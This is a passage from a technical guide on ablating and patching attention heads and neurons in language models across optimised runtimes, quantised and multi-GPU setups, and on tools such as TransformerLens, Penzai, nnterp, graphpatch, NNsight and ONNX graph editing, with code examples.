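The Transformers library used to include a switch for turning off chosen heads, but version 5 removed it, according to the release notes in *pypi transformers 5.0.0*. The switch acted inside the attention calculation, so it worked only with the library's plain ("eager") attention code. The slice patch comes after that calculation, so it also works with fused attention.

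If the kernel has already converted the head outputs to FP8, the slice holds scaled numbers. Zero is the same at any scale, but a value from another run may need rescaling. Suppose each token has its own scale factor, and the saved number is 48 at a scale of 0.02, which represents 0.96. If the receiving token has a scale of 0.04, the patch must write 24, because copying the 48 would double the value to 1.92.

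### A neuron as a column

A neuron is a single column in the input to the MLP's last matrix. This matrix is called `mlp.c_proj` in GPT-2's code and `down_proj` in Llama and Qwen models. Searching for `c_proj` in GPT-2 finds two matrices in every layer, because attention also has a matrix with that name.

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, patch at this point in the opening example of NNsight, their library for reading and changing a model's internal values. They set neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to 10, only at the last token of "The truth is the", and the model continued with "lie". They also write the same patch as an ordinary PyTorch pre-hook, which takes six lines of code instead of three. The example shows how to write such a patch, but it gives little evidence of what the three neurons do because it doesn't compare them with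 others.

This also works in a gated MLP, where zeroing the one column removes the whole neuron without touching its gate or up value.

### Ablation by editing weights

Hooks don't help if Python doesn't run between the kernels, as during a CUDA graph replay, or if one operator covers the whole layer, but the weights may still be editable before the runtime compiles the graph. A head affects the rest of the model only through its block of the output projection, $W_O^h$. Setting that block to zero removes the head at every position, whatever its output is.

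Mean ablation also changes the bias. If $\bar r^h$ is the head's average output, the edited layer computes

$$\sum_{k\neq h} r^k W_O^k \;+\; \big(b_O + \bar r^h W_O^h\big)$$

This is exactly what the original layer would compute if head *h* always returned $\bar r^h$. In the toy layer from the start, head 1 had the block (1, 4), head 2 contributed (6, −3) and the bias was (0.5, 0). If head 1's average output is 1.5, the new bias is (0.5, 0) + 1.5 × (1, 4) = (2, 6), and the layer returns (8, 3), the same result as patching the activation to 1.5.

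For head 9.9, the edit takes three lines:

```python
W, b = proj.weight.data, proj.bias.data   # W: 768 inputs x 768 outputs
b += mean_r @ W[cols]                     # leave out for zero ablation
W[cols] = 0
```

The second line must run before the third because it uses the original weights. The average must come from a program that exposes the head's output, such as an ordinary copy of the model. The same bias edit works for any constant, including the one used in optimal ablation, as long as the constant is the same at every position.

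A neuron needs only one row. With `i` as its index, `mean_a` as its average activation and `mlp` as the layer's `mlp.c_proj`, the edit is:

```python
mlp.bias.data += mean_a * mlp.weight.data[i]
mlp.weight.data[i] = 0
```

Both edits depend on how the program stores its matrices. Hugging Face's *Custom Layers and Utilities* describes GPT-2's layer type as a linear layer with transposed weights, so each row of `W` belongs to one input. In a standard PyTorch linear layer, each column belongs to one input, so `W[:, cols] = 0` zeroes the head. vLLM transposes GPT-2's matrices as it loads them, so code that edits rows in Transformers must edit columns in vLLM. Because the output projection is square, using the wrong axis raises no error but repeats Huang's mistake of deleting 64 coordinates of the layer's output.

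Many newer models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, have no bias on these matrices. Zero ablation still works, but mean ablation needs a bias term to hold the constant. The model code may have an option to add one. For example, *candle-mi 0.1.7* (docs.rs), an interpretability library written in Rust, has a setting that adds a bias to the output projection. This puts one extra addition in each attention layer, so the graph changes slightly.

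In GPT-2, a head can also be ablated through the value projection. Setting head 9.9's value weights to zero and its value bias to $\bar r^h$ makes every value vector equal to $\bar r^h$. The attention weights sum to one, so the head returns $\bar r^h$ wherever it attends. This edit changes columns 2,112 to 2,175 of the joint projection and leaves the output projection unchanged.

Zeroing weights keeps every tensor the same shape. Pruning deletes the head's weights and makes the matrices smaller, so the graph has to change and later heads start at different columns. Transformers 5 dropped its pruning function. A replacement posted in the Hugging Face forum thread *ImportError for function find_pruneable_heads_and_indices* shifts each head's index left by the number of lower-numbered heads already removed. If head 3 of layer 9 is gone, head 9 in that layer starts at column 512 instead of 576.

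### When to edit, and what quantisation changes

It is safest to edit the weights before the runtime loads the model, because the runtime may rearrange them afterwards, and editing a tensor that the kernel no longer reads has no effect. According to comments in vLLM's code for linear layers, a quantisation method can replace a layer's parameters with new ones after loading. On CPUs, vLLM can also discard the original matrix once it has prepared the weights for its own kernel.

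Editing the weights in advance can be slow. If a compiler builds them into the engine, each ablation needs its own build, so a sweep over GPT-2 small's 144 heads would need 144 builds. Weight edits are better suited to ablating a few chosen heads or sets of heads, such as all three name movers at once, than to a full sweep.

Quantised weights make a head harder to locate. If eight four-bit weights are packed into one 32-bit number along the input dimension, head 9.9's columns 576 to 639 become columns 72 to 79. Each of a neuron's weights then shares a number with weights from seven other neurons, so an edit to one neuron must change only four of the 32 bits in each number. vLLM's code adjusts its offsets for packed weights and has special cases for Marlin and bitsandbytes, two widely used systems for low-precision weights. In the GPT-2 code, a developer warns in a comment that the transposing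 step "might break quantized models".

Editing the full-precision weights and then quantising them avoids this arithmetic, but it can disturb other heads. Suppose each block of 128 input dimensions shares a scale factor, and heads 8 and 9 fill one block, dimensions 512 to 639. If head 9 has the largest weight in the block, removing that head changes the scale. Head 8's weights then round differently, so the ablation also slightly changes head 8. Quantising first and then zeroing the stored weights, while keeping the original scales, prevents this.

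### Shared keys and values

Grouped-query attention doesn't affect the slices described so far, because every head still has its own output. For example, head 19 of a Qwen3-8B layer occupies columns 2,432 (19 × 128) to 2,559 of the output projection's input, and no other head uses them.

Its key and value are different. With *H* heads and *K* key-value pairs, head *h* uses pair

$$\left\lfloor \frac{h}{H/K} \right\rfloor$$

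where the brackets mean rounding down. Qwen3-8B has 32 heads and 8 pairs, so head 19 uses pair 4, as do heads 16, 17 and 18. The candle-mi source shows why a group always consists of neighbouring heads: it makes several copies of each pair and gives them to consecutive heads.

In the joint projection, pair 4 has its key in columns 4,608 to 4,735 and its value in columns 5,632 to 5,759. Zeroing the pair's value weights removes all four heads that share it. Candle-mi's key and value hooks come before the copying step, so they also affect the whole group. In plain code like this, patching one copy after that step would change a single head, but fused attention kernels usually read the shared pair directly without copying it.

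### Heads on several GPUs

Tensor parallelism changes the column numbers, because each GPU counts its own heads from zero. If GPT-2 small runs on four GPUs, each holds three heads per layer:

| GPU | Heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 1 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 6, 7, 8 |
| 3 | 9, 10, 11 |

Head 9 is the first head on the last GPU, where it occupies columns 0 to 63 of a tensor with only 192 columns. With *n* heads per GPU, head *h* is on GPU $\lfloor h/n \rfloor$, and its local number is the remainder of *h* divided by *n*. vLLM requires the heads to divide evenly among the GPUs, so GPT-2 small can run on four GPUs but not on five.

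Using the single-GPU column numbers can fail silently. PyTorch treats columns 576 to 639 of a 192-column tensor as an empty slice, so setting them to zero does nothing, and the head would appear to have no effect. Head 2's columns, 128 to 191, exist on every GPU, so running the same hook on all four ablates heads 2, 5, 8 and 11 together.

Neurons follow the same rule. The table gives some examples for both models, with the GPUs again numbered from zero.

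| Value | Columns on one GPU | Columns on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, output of head 9 | 576–639 | GPU 3, 0–63 |
| GPT-2 small, neuron 2,000 | 2,000 | GPU 2, 464 |
| Qwen3-8B, output of head 19 | 2,432–2,559 | GPU 2, 384–511 |
| Qwen3-8B, key for head 19 in the joint projection | 4,608–4,735 | GPU 2, 1,024–1,151 |
| Qwen3-8B, up value of neuron 10,000 | 22,288 | GPU 3, 3,856 |

The last two rows change more than the others because vLLM divides each part of a merged matrix separately. Each GPU holds its share of the queries, followed by its share of the keys and then the values. In the MLP, each GPU holds 3,072 gate values followed by 3,072 up values.

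If there are more GPUs than key-value heads, vLLM copies the key-value heads. On 16 GPUs, each GPU would hold two of Qwen3-8B's query heads and one key-value head, and each key-value head would be on two GPUs. A patch to a key must then change both copies, or it will reach only two of the four query heads that share it.

Mean ablation by weight edits also requires changing the bias on the right GPU. The GPUs add their partial results together, so the bias must enter the sum only once, and vLLM adds it on GPU 0. To mean-ablate head 9.9 in a model that is already on four GPUs, a researcher has to zero the weights on GPU 3 and change the bias on GPU 0. GPU 3 has a copy of the bias, but editing it does nothing. AWS Neuron's *Tensor Parallelism (TP)*, which documents Amazon's software for its own AI chips, describes a similar layout, with the output projection and the MLP's last matrix split by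 input dimension and the biases copied to every device. Editing the weights before the runtime divides them avoids having to work out which GPUs to edit.

### What remains out of reach

A weight edit applies to every token of every prompt, so it can't ablate a head at only one position or insert the value the head had on another prompt. Wang and colleagues used means that differed between sentence templates, and reproducing them would require a separate edited model for each template. An engine that serves several requests together would ablate the head in all of them, so the unedited baseline needs a separate run or a second copy of the model.

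Slice patches avoid these limits, but they need a place where code can run between the attention kernel and the output projection. Without one, someone has to insert a new operator, which changes the graph.

Neither method can set an individual attention weight, because a fused kernel never stores the finished attention weights. Weight edits can crudely replace a head's whole attention pattern. Setting the head's query weights and query bias to zero makes all its scores equal, so it averages the value vectors of all unmasked tokens. This tests whether the head's attention pattern matters, but it can't copy the pattern from another prompt or block attention to a single token.

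Single connections between heads also cannot be patched in isolation, because overwriting a head's slice changes the input of every later component. The exception is the direct path from a head to the logits, which can be patched if the program exposes both the head output and the final residual stream. The researcher can save both, add $(\tilde r^h - r^h)W_O^h$ to the saved stream, and recompute the final normalisation and the logits outside the graph. This is enough to find the name movers, but patching the paths into their queries would require a graph with a separate copy of the residual stream for each receiving head.

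## How can a model be rebuilt with explicit heads and neurons?

If an optimised graph does not expose a value, a researcher can load the same weights into a second implementation that computes the value explicitly and stores it. This implementation is slower and uses more memory, but it can expose attention weights, each head's contribution to the residual stream, and a separate input for every head. The best-known library for this is TransformerLens, which has recently changed how much of a model it rebuilds.

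### From one transformer to many adapters

In ordinary PyTorch code, weights are fairly easy to extract but activations are much harder, according to TransformerLens' *transformer lens.HookedTransformer*. The library's original solution was HookedTransformer, a single transformer implementation its developers wrote by hand. To study GPT-2 or Llama, a researcher loaded that model's weights into HookedTransformer.

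HookedTransformer keeps the weights of each head separate. As TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026) shows, a layer's query weights form one array with a head axis, which for GPT-2 small has shape 12 × 768 × 64. The output projection stacks the twelve blocks $W_O^h$ into an array of shape 12 × 64 × 768. The queries, keys, values and head outputs also have a head axis, so a researcher can select head 9 by its index instead of working out that it occupies columns 576 to 639. Each of these tensors passes through a hook point, which returns it unchanged unless someone has attached code there.

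The design let researchers write an experiment once and run it on any supported model. However, *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) explains that developers had to map every new architecture into the shared program. This took considerable work, and any difference from the Hugging Face version could introduce a bug. By version 2.0, the library covered roughly two dozen model families, and requests for others kept coming in.

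Version 3.0, released in April 2026, keeps the Hugging Face model and wraps it in a layer of code called TransformerBridge. Each architecture has an adapter that specifies where the embeddings, attention layers, MLPs and normalisation are. The bridge then attaches hooks with the same names in every model. At release, the bridge supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. HookedTransformer still works in version 3, but Larson intends to remove it in the next major version.

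The bridge still reimplements the attention calculation in many models, because it has to compute the scores before the softmax and the weights after it as separate steps to expose them. For Llama, Gemma, Qwen and similar models, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.position_embeddings_attention module* describes a component that repeats the attention calculation step by step instead of calling Hugging Face's code. GPT-2 has another such component. The developers have reduced the hand-written code from a whole transformer to its attention layers.

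MLPs need less rebuilding because an eager program already stores each layer's neuron activations. The bridge adds a hook, `hook_pre`, after the first matrix to expose each neuron's value before the activation function.

### Inside the attention component

Hugging Face stores GPT-2's query, key and value matrices as one joint matrix. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/generalized_components/joint_qkv_attention.py* (2026), an annotated copy of the source code, shows how the bridge takes it apart. For GPT-2 small and a prompt of *N* tokens, the component does the following:

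1. When the model loads, cut the 768 × 2,304 matrix into three 768 × 768 matrices and the bias into three vectors. Make a separate linear layer from each pair.
2. Run the three layers on the normalised residual stream. Each output has shape *N* × 768, and its hook presents it as *N* × 12 × 64, with one index per head.
3. Take the dot products of each head's queries and keys, divide by √64 = 8, and mask the scores so that no token can attend to later ones. The result has shape 12 × *N* × *N*.
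4. Pass the scores through a hook.
5. Apply the softmax and pass the attention weights through another hook.
6. Multiply the weights by the values to get the twelve head outputs, and join them side by side.
7. Multiply by the output projection, either all at once or one head at a time.

Steps 3 to 6 replace the calculation that a fused kernel does in tiles. TransformerLens also makes Hugging Face use its eager attention code, so that hooks can reach the scores and weights in models where the bridge calls that code.

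Patching before the softmax has a different effect from patching after it. In the earlier example of fused attention, one query had weights of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8 on four tokens with values 10, 4, 1 and 6, which gave a head output of 3.5. To block attention to the third token, a researcher could set its score to minus infinity before the softmax, which raises the other weights to 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 and the head output to 6. Setting the token's weight to zero after the softmax leaves the other weights unchanged and lowers the output to 3. The first patch shows the head's output when its attention is redistributed to the other tokens, while the second only removes the third token's contribution.

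The scores hook comes after the mask, so a patch must leave the masked scores unchanged. Replacing one with an ordinary number would let a token attend to later tokens.

In models with grouped-query attention, the attention component copies each key and value for every head that shares it. There is no hook right after the copying, so patching a key affects every head in the group. But each head has its own attention scores, so a researcher can change one head's attention by patching those.

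Two details of the bridge can make a patch fail without an error. Its `hooks` function ignores unrecognised hook names, so a misspelt name leaves the run unpatched and the head appears to have no effect. The `add_hook` function raises an error for such names. TransformerLens also adds a beginning-of-sequence token to text prompts by default, which shifts every later token by one position.

### Separate results and inputs for each head

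By default, the component gives all the heads the same input in step 2 and combines them in step 7. Three options change this.

| Option | What it stores | What a researcher can patch |
|---|---|---|
| `use_attn_result` | Each head's contribution $r^h W_O^h$ | What one head adds to the stream |
| `use_attn_in` | One copy of the input for each head | Everything one head reads |
| `use_split_qkv_input` | Separate copies for each head's query, key and value | What one head reads for one purpose |

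The first option exposes the head's contribution, the vector of width 768 that Nanda's method of edge patching subtracts and adds. It also allows changes that are impossible through the head output, such as removing exactly the part of the contribution that points towards the logit of "Mary". The head output has only 64 numbers, so patching it can move the contribution only within a space of at most 64 dimensions.

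The last option makes it possible to patch a single connection between two heads. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a head in layer 8 affects where name mover 9.9 attends. The code below changes only what 9.9 reads for its query at the last token:

```python
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
bridge.set_use_split_qkv_input(True)

def patch(q_in, hook):           # batch x position x head x 768
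    q_in = q_in.clone()
    q_in[:, -1, 9] = new_input   # last token, head 9
    return q_in

bridge.add_hook("blocks.9.attn.hook_q_input", patch)
logits = bridge(corrupted_tokens)
```

The bridge makes the copies after normalisation, but a head's contribution is added to the stream before it. To compute `new_input`, the researcher should therefore take the unnormalised stream from the corrupted run, subtract the sender's contribution, add its contribution from the clean run, and normalise the result. Adding the difference between the two contributions directly to the copy would make the change the wrong size. If normalisation divides the stream at that token by 5, a difference of 2 in one coordinate should become about 0.4 (before the layer's fixed weights are applied).

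When each head has its own copy of the input, applying the full query matrix to all twelve copies would compute queries for all twelve heads from each copy, 144 in total, of which only 12 are needed. The component therefore multiplies each copy by only its own head's slice of the matrix.

The separate copies are convenient but not necessary. A researcher can multiply `new_input` by head 9's query weights outside the model, add the bias, and overwrite the head's 64 query numbers with the result. The rest of the model then behaves as if the input had changed. This also works in an optimised graph that stores the queries as a slice of the joint projection, so edge patching doesn't always require a rebuilt model. But rebuilding the model makes it much easier to repeat the patch for many pairs of heads.

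In models with grouped-query attention, editing one head's input with `use_attn_in` can also affect other heads, because the joint component's code uses the first few input copies for the shared keys and values as well. With 32 heads and 8 key-value pairs, editing head 4's copy would change both head 4's query and key-value pair 4, which serves heads 16 to 19. The coverage report shows that the tests never reached the line that does this. `use_split_qkv_input` avoids the problem because it gives each key-value pair its own copies.

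None of these options applies to every model. TransformerLens raises an error if no attention layer in the model supports the chosen option. If only some layers support it, the library gives a warning that lists them.

### Two meanings of `hook_result`

In the old code, `hook_result` holds each head's separate contribution, with shape batch × position × head × 768. The documentation of the new structure lists it as an old name for the output of the whole layer, which has no head axis. A researcher who follows the wrong description could patch the wrong tensor.

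For GPT-2, the source code supports reading `hook_result` as per-head output when `use_attn_result` is on. The joint component has a separate branch that computes each head's result before summing them. The list of old names in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.attention module* no longer redirects `hook_result` to a layer-wide tensor. The structure page probably describes an earlier arrangement, or what `hook_result` returns when the option is off.

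In CodeGen, a family of models that write computer code, the name does refer to the whole layer's output, as TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/generalized_components/codegen_attention.py* (2026) shows. CodeGen's attention code has no per-head branch, but its component is a subtype of the joint one, so the library's check for supported layers appears to accept it. If so, turning on the option for CodeGen would have no effect and raise no error.

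In any model, the tensor's shape shows whether the heads are separate. If it has four axes, `result[:, :, 9]` is head 9's contribution. If it has three, the same expression returns coordinate 9 of the layer's output, which mixes all the heads, much like the mistake Huang found. As a further check, the per-head results plus the projection's bias should add up to the layer's output.

### What the extra tensors cost

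The sizes below are for one layer of GPT-2 small, with one prompt of 1,024 tokens and four bytes per number.

| Tensor | Numbers stored | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Layer output | 1,024 × 768 | 3.1 MB |
| Head outputs before projection | 1,024 × 12 × 64 | 3.1 MB |
| Neuron activations | 1,024 × 3,072 | 12.6 MB |
| Per-head results | 1,024 × 12 × 768 | 37.7 MB |
| One input copy per head | 1,024 × 12 × 768 | 37.7 MB |
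| Attention weights | 12 × 1,024 × 1,024 | 50.3 MB |
| Separate query, key and value inputs | 3 × 1,024 × 12 × 768 | 113.2 MB |

Saving the per-head results of all twelve layers takes 453 MB, and saving the attention weights takes 604 MB. A batch of 32 such prompts would need about 14 GB for the results and 19 GB for the attention weights.

Attention weights take less memory than per-head results for short prompts, but their memory grows faster with prompt length. The two take equal memory when the number of tokens in the prompt equals the width of the residual stream, which is 768 for GPT-2 small. Larger models have wider streams, so their per-head results remain larger up to longer prompts. In one layer of Qwen3-8B at 1,024 tokens, the attention weights take 134 MB and the per-head results 537 MB.

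The old TransformerLens code could need far more memory to compute these results than to store them. It multiplied each head output elementwise by its block of the output projection, then summed over the 64 coordinates. If stored in full, the products take 1,024 × 12 × 64 × 768 × 4 bytes, or 2.4 GB, while the final result takes 37.7 MB. An ordinary matrix multiplication for each head gives the same result without storing the products. TransformerLens includes a warning that the option can easily exhaust GPU memory, and in the old code this step would be the main reason.

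This overhead matters little for most circuit studies. With the 14-token prompt about John and Mary, the per-head results take about 0.5 MB per layer. For longer prompts, a researcher can leave the option off, save the head outputs, and multiply only the outputs of interest by their heads' blocks of the output projection.

### Penzai: a model as an editable tree

Penzai, a library for Google's JAX framework, also reimplements models but doesn't depend on hooks. It represents a model as a tree of small parts, such as a softmax or a mask, and the printed tree is a complete list of the steps the model runs. To patch a value, a researcher inserts a new part after the one that produces it. This creates a patched copy and leaves the original unchanged. The two share weights in memory, so the patched copy of a 7-billion-parameter model needs almost no extra memory.

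Penzai's *Induction Heads in Gemma 7B* (2024) demonstrates the method by looking for induction heads in Gemma 7B, which has 28 layers of 16 heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. The prompt is a random string of 20 digits, repeated once. An induction head in the second half should attend 19 tokens back, so the tutorial ranks all 448 heads by their average attention weight at that distance.

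It then disables the ten highest-ranked heads by inserting a new part after each softmax. If $A$ is a head's table of attention weights and $B$ is a table that puts all the weight on the first token, the new part returns

$$B + m\,(A - B)$$

where $m$ is 1 for a head to keep and 0 for a head to disable. A disabled head copies only from the beginning-of-sequence token, which these heads already tend to attend to when there is nothing to copy. The replacement is therefore closer to the model's normal behaviour than a zero would be. However, it edits the finished attention weights, so it can't be used with fused attention.

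Disabling the ten heads severely damaged the model's ability to repeat the digits. It also reduced accuracy on other repeated digit strings and, to a lesser extent, on repeated words, but had little effect on ordinary sentences. Disabling just four of the heads (20.13, 21.1, 21.2 and 21.5) was enough to make the model fail on the digits, and it recovered when any one of the four was switched back on.

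This redundancy also made the gradients misleading. In the intact model, slightly weakening any one of the ten heads barely changed the predictions. With all ten disabled, restoring a small fraction of head 21.2 raised the average log-probability of the correct digit by 1.75 times that fraction. An attribution score from the intact model would therefore have missed the heads that the copying depended on. The tutorial is meant to show the tools, not to measure the circuit carefully, but the result fits the evidence on backup heads in GPT-2 small.

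Edits to the tree can also separate direct effects from indirect ones. Penzai's example makes two copies of the residual stream and two of each layer. Both copies of a layer read from the "indirect" stream. One writes back to that stream, where later layers can use its output, and the other writes to a "direct" stream that leads only to the logits. A researcher can then patch a head's direct effect on the logits without changing what later layers receive. With hooks, the same experiment usually takes several runs to save values and swap them in.

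Because the patch is part of the model, JAX can compile them together, as the tutorial does when it calculates gradients. The compiler may fuse the patch with neighbouring operations, but it must preserve the patch's effect on the output. PyTorch doesn't guarantee this for a Python hook on a compiled model.

### nnterp: the original code with standard names

Researchers can also get consistent module names without rewriting the model. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) is a thin wrapper around the NNsight library. GPT-2 keeps its layers under `transformer.h` and Llama under `model.layers`, but nnterp lets researchers use `layers` for both. It covers more than 50 model variants and runs Hugging Face's own code.

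When a model loads, nnterp checks that tensors have the expected shapes and that changing them affects the output. Version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers library changed what Qwen and Llama layers return, from a tuple whose first item was the activation tensor to the tensor itself. Code that took item 0 then got only the activations for the first prompt in the batch instead of the whole tensor. Dumas reports that the change caused silent errors in many experiments and that nnterp's tests caught it on the first day.

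The only fine-grained values nnterp exposes directly are attention weights, and only with the slower eager attention code. It finds them by the name of a variable inside Hugging Face's function, so a release that renames the variable can break the feature. Dumas leaves queries, keys, values and the activations inside MLPs to future work. To patch a single head output or neuron, a researcher has to use NNsight directly and find the right module for each architecture. nnterp therefore helps most with whole layers, because the original code already stores the values needed to patch them.

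### When reimplementation is worth it

Dumas argues that rewriting a model takes manual work for each architecture and introduces numerical differences from the original. This objection applies less to the bridge than it did to HookedTransformer, because the bridge leaves everything outside attention to Hugging Face. But attention differs between architectures in small ways that are easy to get wrong. CodeGen applies its position encoding to only some of each head's coordinates, packs its joint matrix in an unusual order, and divides the scores after masking them instead of before. TransformerLens needs separate code for all of this, including two functions adapted from Hugging Face's source. These functions don't update automatically when Hugging Face changes the originals.

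Tests reduce this risk but don't remove it. In the run for the May 2026 coverage report, the tests executed 86% of the joint component. They didn't execute the lines that scale scores by layer number or compute them in 32-bit precision, although some models with GPT-2's architecture use these settings. The untested lines may well be correct, but anyone studying such a model should first compare its outputs with Hugging Face's.

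The main advantage of rewriting attention is access to values that the original program doesn't compute separately or doesn't keep. An eager rebuilt model also supports a backward pass, so it can serve as the trainable copy that attribution patching needs. It also stores the attention weights that AtP\* uses to correct for saturation.

A rebuilt model is still a different program from the optimised one. The bridge needs a PyTorch model, so it can't load a compiled TensorRT engine. It accepts Hugging Face models that are already quantised, which may bring the rebuilt model closer to the deployed version. Even with identical weights, eager and fused attention round differently, which according to TransformerLens leads to differences of around 0.001 in 32-bit precision.

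Reimplementing a model adds risk and little benefit when the experiment only zeroes a head or replaces a neuron's activation, because ordinary model code already stores the head's output and the neuron's activation. Reimplementation is much more useful for experiments on attention weights or on many connections between heads. A researcher who finds a circuit in the reimplemented model can then repeat the most important head and neuron patches in the optimised one.

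## How can individual operators be patched in an existing graph?

A researcher can insert a patch between two operators in a model's existing graph without rebuilding the model. This works wherever one operator passes a tensor to another, even if the model's developers provided no hook there. With a PyTorch model, a tool first has to record the operators. A model exported to a file format such as ONNX already includes a list of its operators, which the researcher can edit directly.

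### What module hooks miss

A PyTorch model is a tree of modules, which are objects that hold weights and a `forward` function. An ordinary hook runs just before or just after that function, so it can change a module's inputs and outputs but not the values computed in between.

The slice patches described earlier work because the tensors they change happen to be inputs to modules. In Llama's MLP, for example, the code computes the neuron activations by multiplying two tensors with an ordinary `*`, so no module outputs them. A hook can change them only because the next step, `down_proj`, is a module. If several later steps used the activations, all of those steps would have to be modules, and the researcher would have to patch the input of each one.

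Module hooks often can't patch attention weights. In Hugging Face's eager code for Llama, every step from the softmax to the multiplication by the values is a plain function, not a module. The attention layer returns the weights along with its output, so a hook can read them. But the layer has already used them by then, so changing the returned copy doesn't affect the model's answer.

### graphpatch

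The graphpatch library uses PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, to extract a graph of a model's operations, and lets researchers patch any node by name. The example in its documentation patches `transformer.h_17.mlp.act.mul_3`, a multiplication inside the activation function of the 18th layer's MLP.

The name looks cryptic, but it follows from the code. GPT-2 uses an approximation of GELU:

$$\text{GELU}(x) \approx 0.5x\left(1+\tanh\left(\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\big(x+0.044715\,x^3\big)\right)\right)$$

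Hugging Face's version computes $x^3$ with a power function, which leaves four multiplications. In the order Python performs them, they are 0.5 times $x$, 0.044715 times $x^3$, $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times the sum in brackets, and the final product. PyTorch names them `mul`, `mul_1`, `mul_2` and `mul_3`. In a GPT-2 model, `mul_3` should therefore hold the neuron activations. The code below saves them and then sets neuron 2,000 to zero:

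```python
pg = PatchableGraph(model, **inputs, use_cache=False)
node = "transformer.h_17.mlp.act.mul_3"
neuron = (slice(None), slice(None), 2000)    # batch, position, neuron

with pg.patch({node: [probe := ProbePatch(), ZeroPatch(slice=neuron)]}):
    output = pg(**inputs)
```

The library applies the patches in order, so `probe.activation` holds the values from before the ablation. An ordinary hook could also change this tensor, because it is the output of GPT-2's activation module. But only a tool that works on single operations can reach `mul_2`, the input to the tanh function.

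Gradients can pass through the patches, so a researcher can use gradient descent to choose a replacement value, as optimal ablation requires. The library also supports models spread over several GPUs and models with 8-bit weights.

However, torch.compile can't trace all Python code. If it fails on part of a model, graphpatch falls back to that part's inputs, outputs and stored parameters, which is about what module hooks offer. torch.compile also can't trace Hugging Face's key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens during text generation, so the example sets `use_cache=False`. graphpatch 0.2.3 was tested with Transformers 4.45.2 and released well before version 5, so newer models may need the fallback more often.

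### NNsight's two graphs

NNsight, which nnterp builds on, represents an experiment as a second graph connected to the model's own. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this the intervention graph. A "getter" carries a value from the model to the experiment, and a "setter" carries a value back. In a head ablation, for example, a getter takes the tensor that feeds the output projection, the experiment sets the head's columns to zero, and a setter passes the result to the projection.

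The combined graph must not contain a loop. A researcher can't use layer 10's output to change layer 5's input in the same run, because layer 10 depends on layer 5. However, they can copy layer 10's output from an earlier run.

Keeping the experiment separate also lets a researcher save it and send it to another computer. NDIF, a service from the same team, keeps large models loaded and runs experiments on them for many users, so researchers can patch models too large for their own hardware.

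In NNsight's original design, the steps of the model's graph were whole modules, so it had the same limit as ordinary hooks. The graphpatch documentation still describes NNsight this way, but the current version has a `.source` feature that traces the operations inside a module's `forward` function, so a researcher can select a softmax or a multiplication there. NNsight's `edit()` function also makes a change persist across runs.

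Neither library can access the intermediate values inside a fused kernel, so a researcher who wants to change attention weights still has to load the model with eager attention.

### Editing an ONNX file

An ONNX file stores a list of operators, and each entry gives the operator's type and the names of the tensors it reads and writes. Other lists hold the weights and the names of the graph's inputs and outputs. Two operators are connected when one reads a tensor that the other writes, so changing a tensor name in an entry reroutes the data.

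The example below is a chess network from the Leela Chess Zero project. It has 15 layers, each with 24 heads of width 32, so the head outputs of a layer fill 768 columns. To mask a head in layer 12, counting from zero, a researcher does the following:

1. Find the tensor that feeds the output projection. If the operators have no useful names, start at the layer's softmax and follow the data forward. The next matrix product multiplies the attention weights by the values, and the following operators join the heads side by side. The first product with a stored weight matrix after that is the output projection.
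2. Add the tensor to the graph's outputs, so that the runtime returns the head outputs after every run.
3. Add a new graph input for the mask, with one number for each column.
4. Insert a multiplication of the head outputs by the mask, and make the projection read the result.
5. Save the file, and load it with the runtime's fusions turned off.

```python
import onnx
from onnx import helper

model = onnx.shape_inference.infer_shapes(onnx.load("lc0.onnx"))
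g = model.graph

# Step 1: the output projection of layer 12, and the tensor it reads
i, proj = next((i, n) for i, n in enumerate(g.node)
               if n.name.endswith("encoder12/mha/out/dense/w"))
heads = proj.input[0]

# Step 2: return the head outputs
info = next(v for v in g.value_info if v.name == heads)
g.output.append(info)

# Step 3: add the mask, in the same number format
dtype = info.type.tensor_type.elem_type
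g.input.append(helper.make_tensor_value_info("mask", dtype, [768]))

# Step 4: multiply, and reroute the projection
proj.input[0] = "masked_heads"
g.node.insert(i, helper.make_node("Mul", [heads, "mask"], ["masked_heads"]))
onnx.save(model, "lc0_masked.onnx")
```

The new operator has to come before the projection in the list, because ONNX requires every tensor to exist before an operator reads it. The researcher can then run the edited file in ONNX Runtime. Here, `board` is an encoded chess position:

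```python
import numpy as np
import onnxruntime as ort

opts = ort.SessionOptions()
opts.graph_optimization_level = ort.GraphOptimizationLevel.ORT_DISABLE_ALL
session = ort.InferenceSession("lc0_masked.onnx", opts)

mask = np.ones(768, dtype=np.float32)
mask[12 * 32 : 13 * 32] = 0          # head 12, columns 384 to 415
name = session.get_inputs()[0].name
outputs = session.run(None, {name: board, "mask": mask})
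```

A mask of ones leaves the model unchanged. Zeros remove a head, and numbers between zero and one weaken it.

For other kinds of patching, the graph needs a second new input, $p$, and an addition after the multiplication. If $r$ holds the layer's head outputs and $m$ is the mask, the projection then reads

$$r' = m \odot r + p$$

where $\odot$ multiplies element by element. To patch a head with its output on another board, the researcher sets $m$ to zero in the head's columns and puts the saved output in the same columns of $p$, with zeros elsewhere. For mean ablation, $p$ holds the head's average output instead.

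Because the mask is an input, one model file is enough for all the heads in a layer, and adding a mask to every layer covers all 360 heads. With weight edits, each ablation would need its own version of the model. A mask with a row for each position can also restrict an ablation to one position. The same masking works for neurons if the mask is applied before the MLP's last matrix product.

### Why the fusions should be off

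ONNX Runtime normally optimises a graph when it loads the file, after the researcher has edited it. The mask's values aren't available at that point, so no correct optimisation can remove the effect of the multiplication. But ONNX Runtime can fuse the multiplication with neighbouring operators, which makes the graph harder to inspect or edit further.

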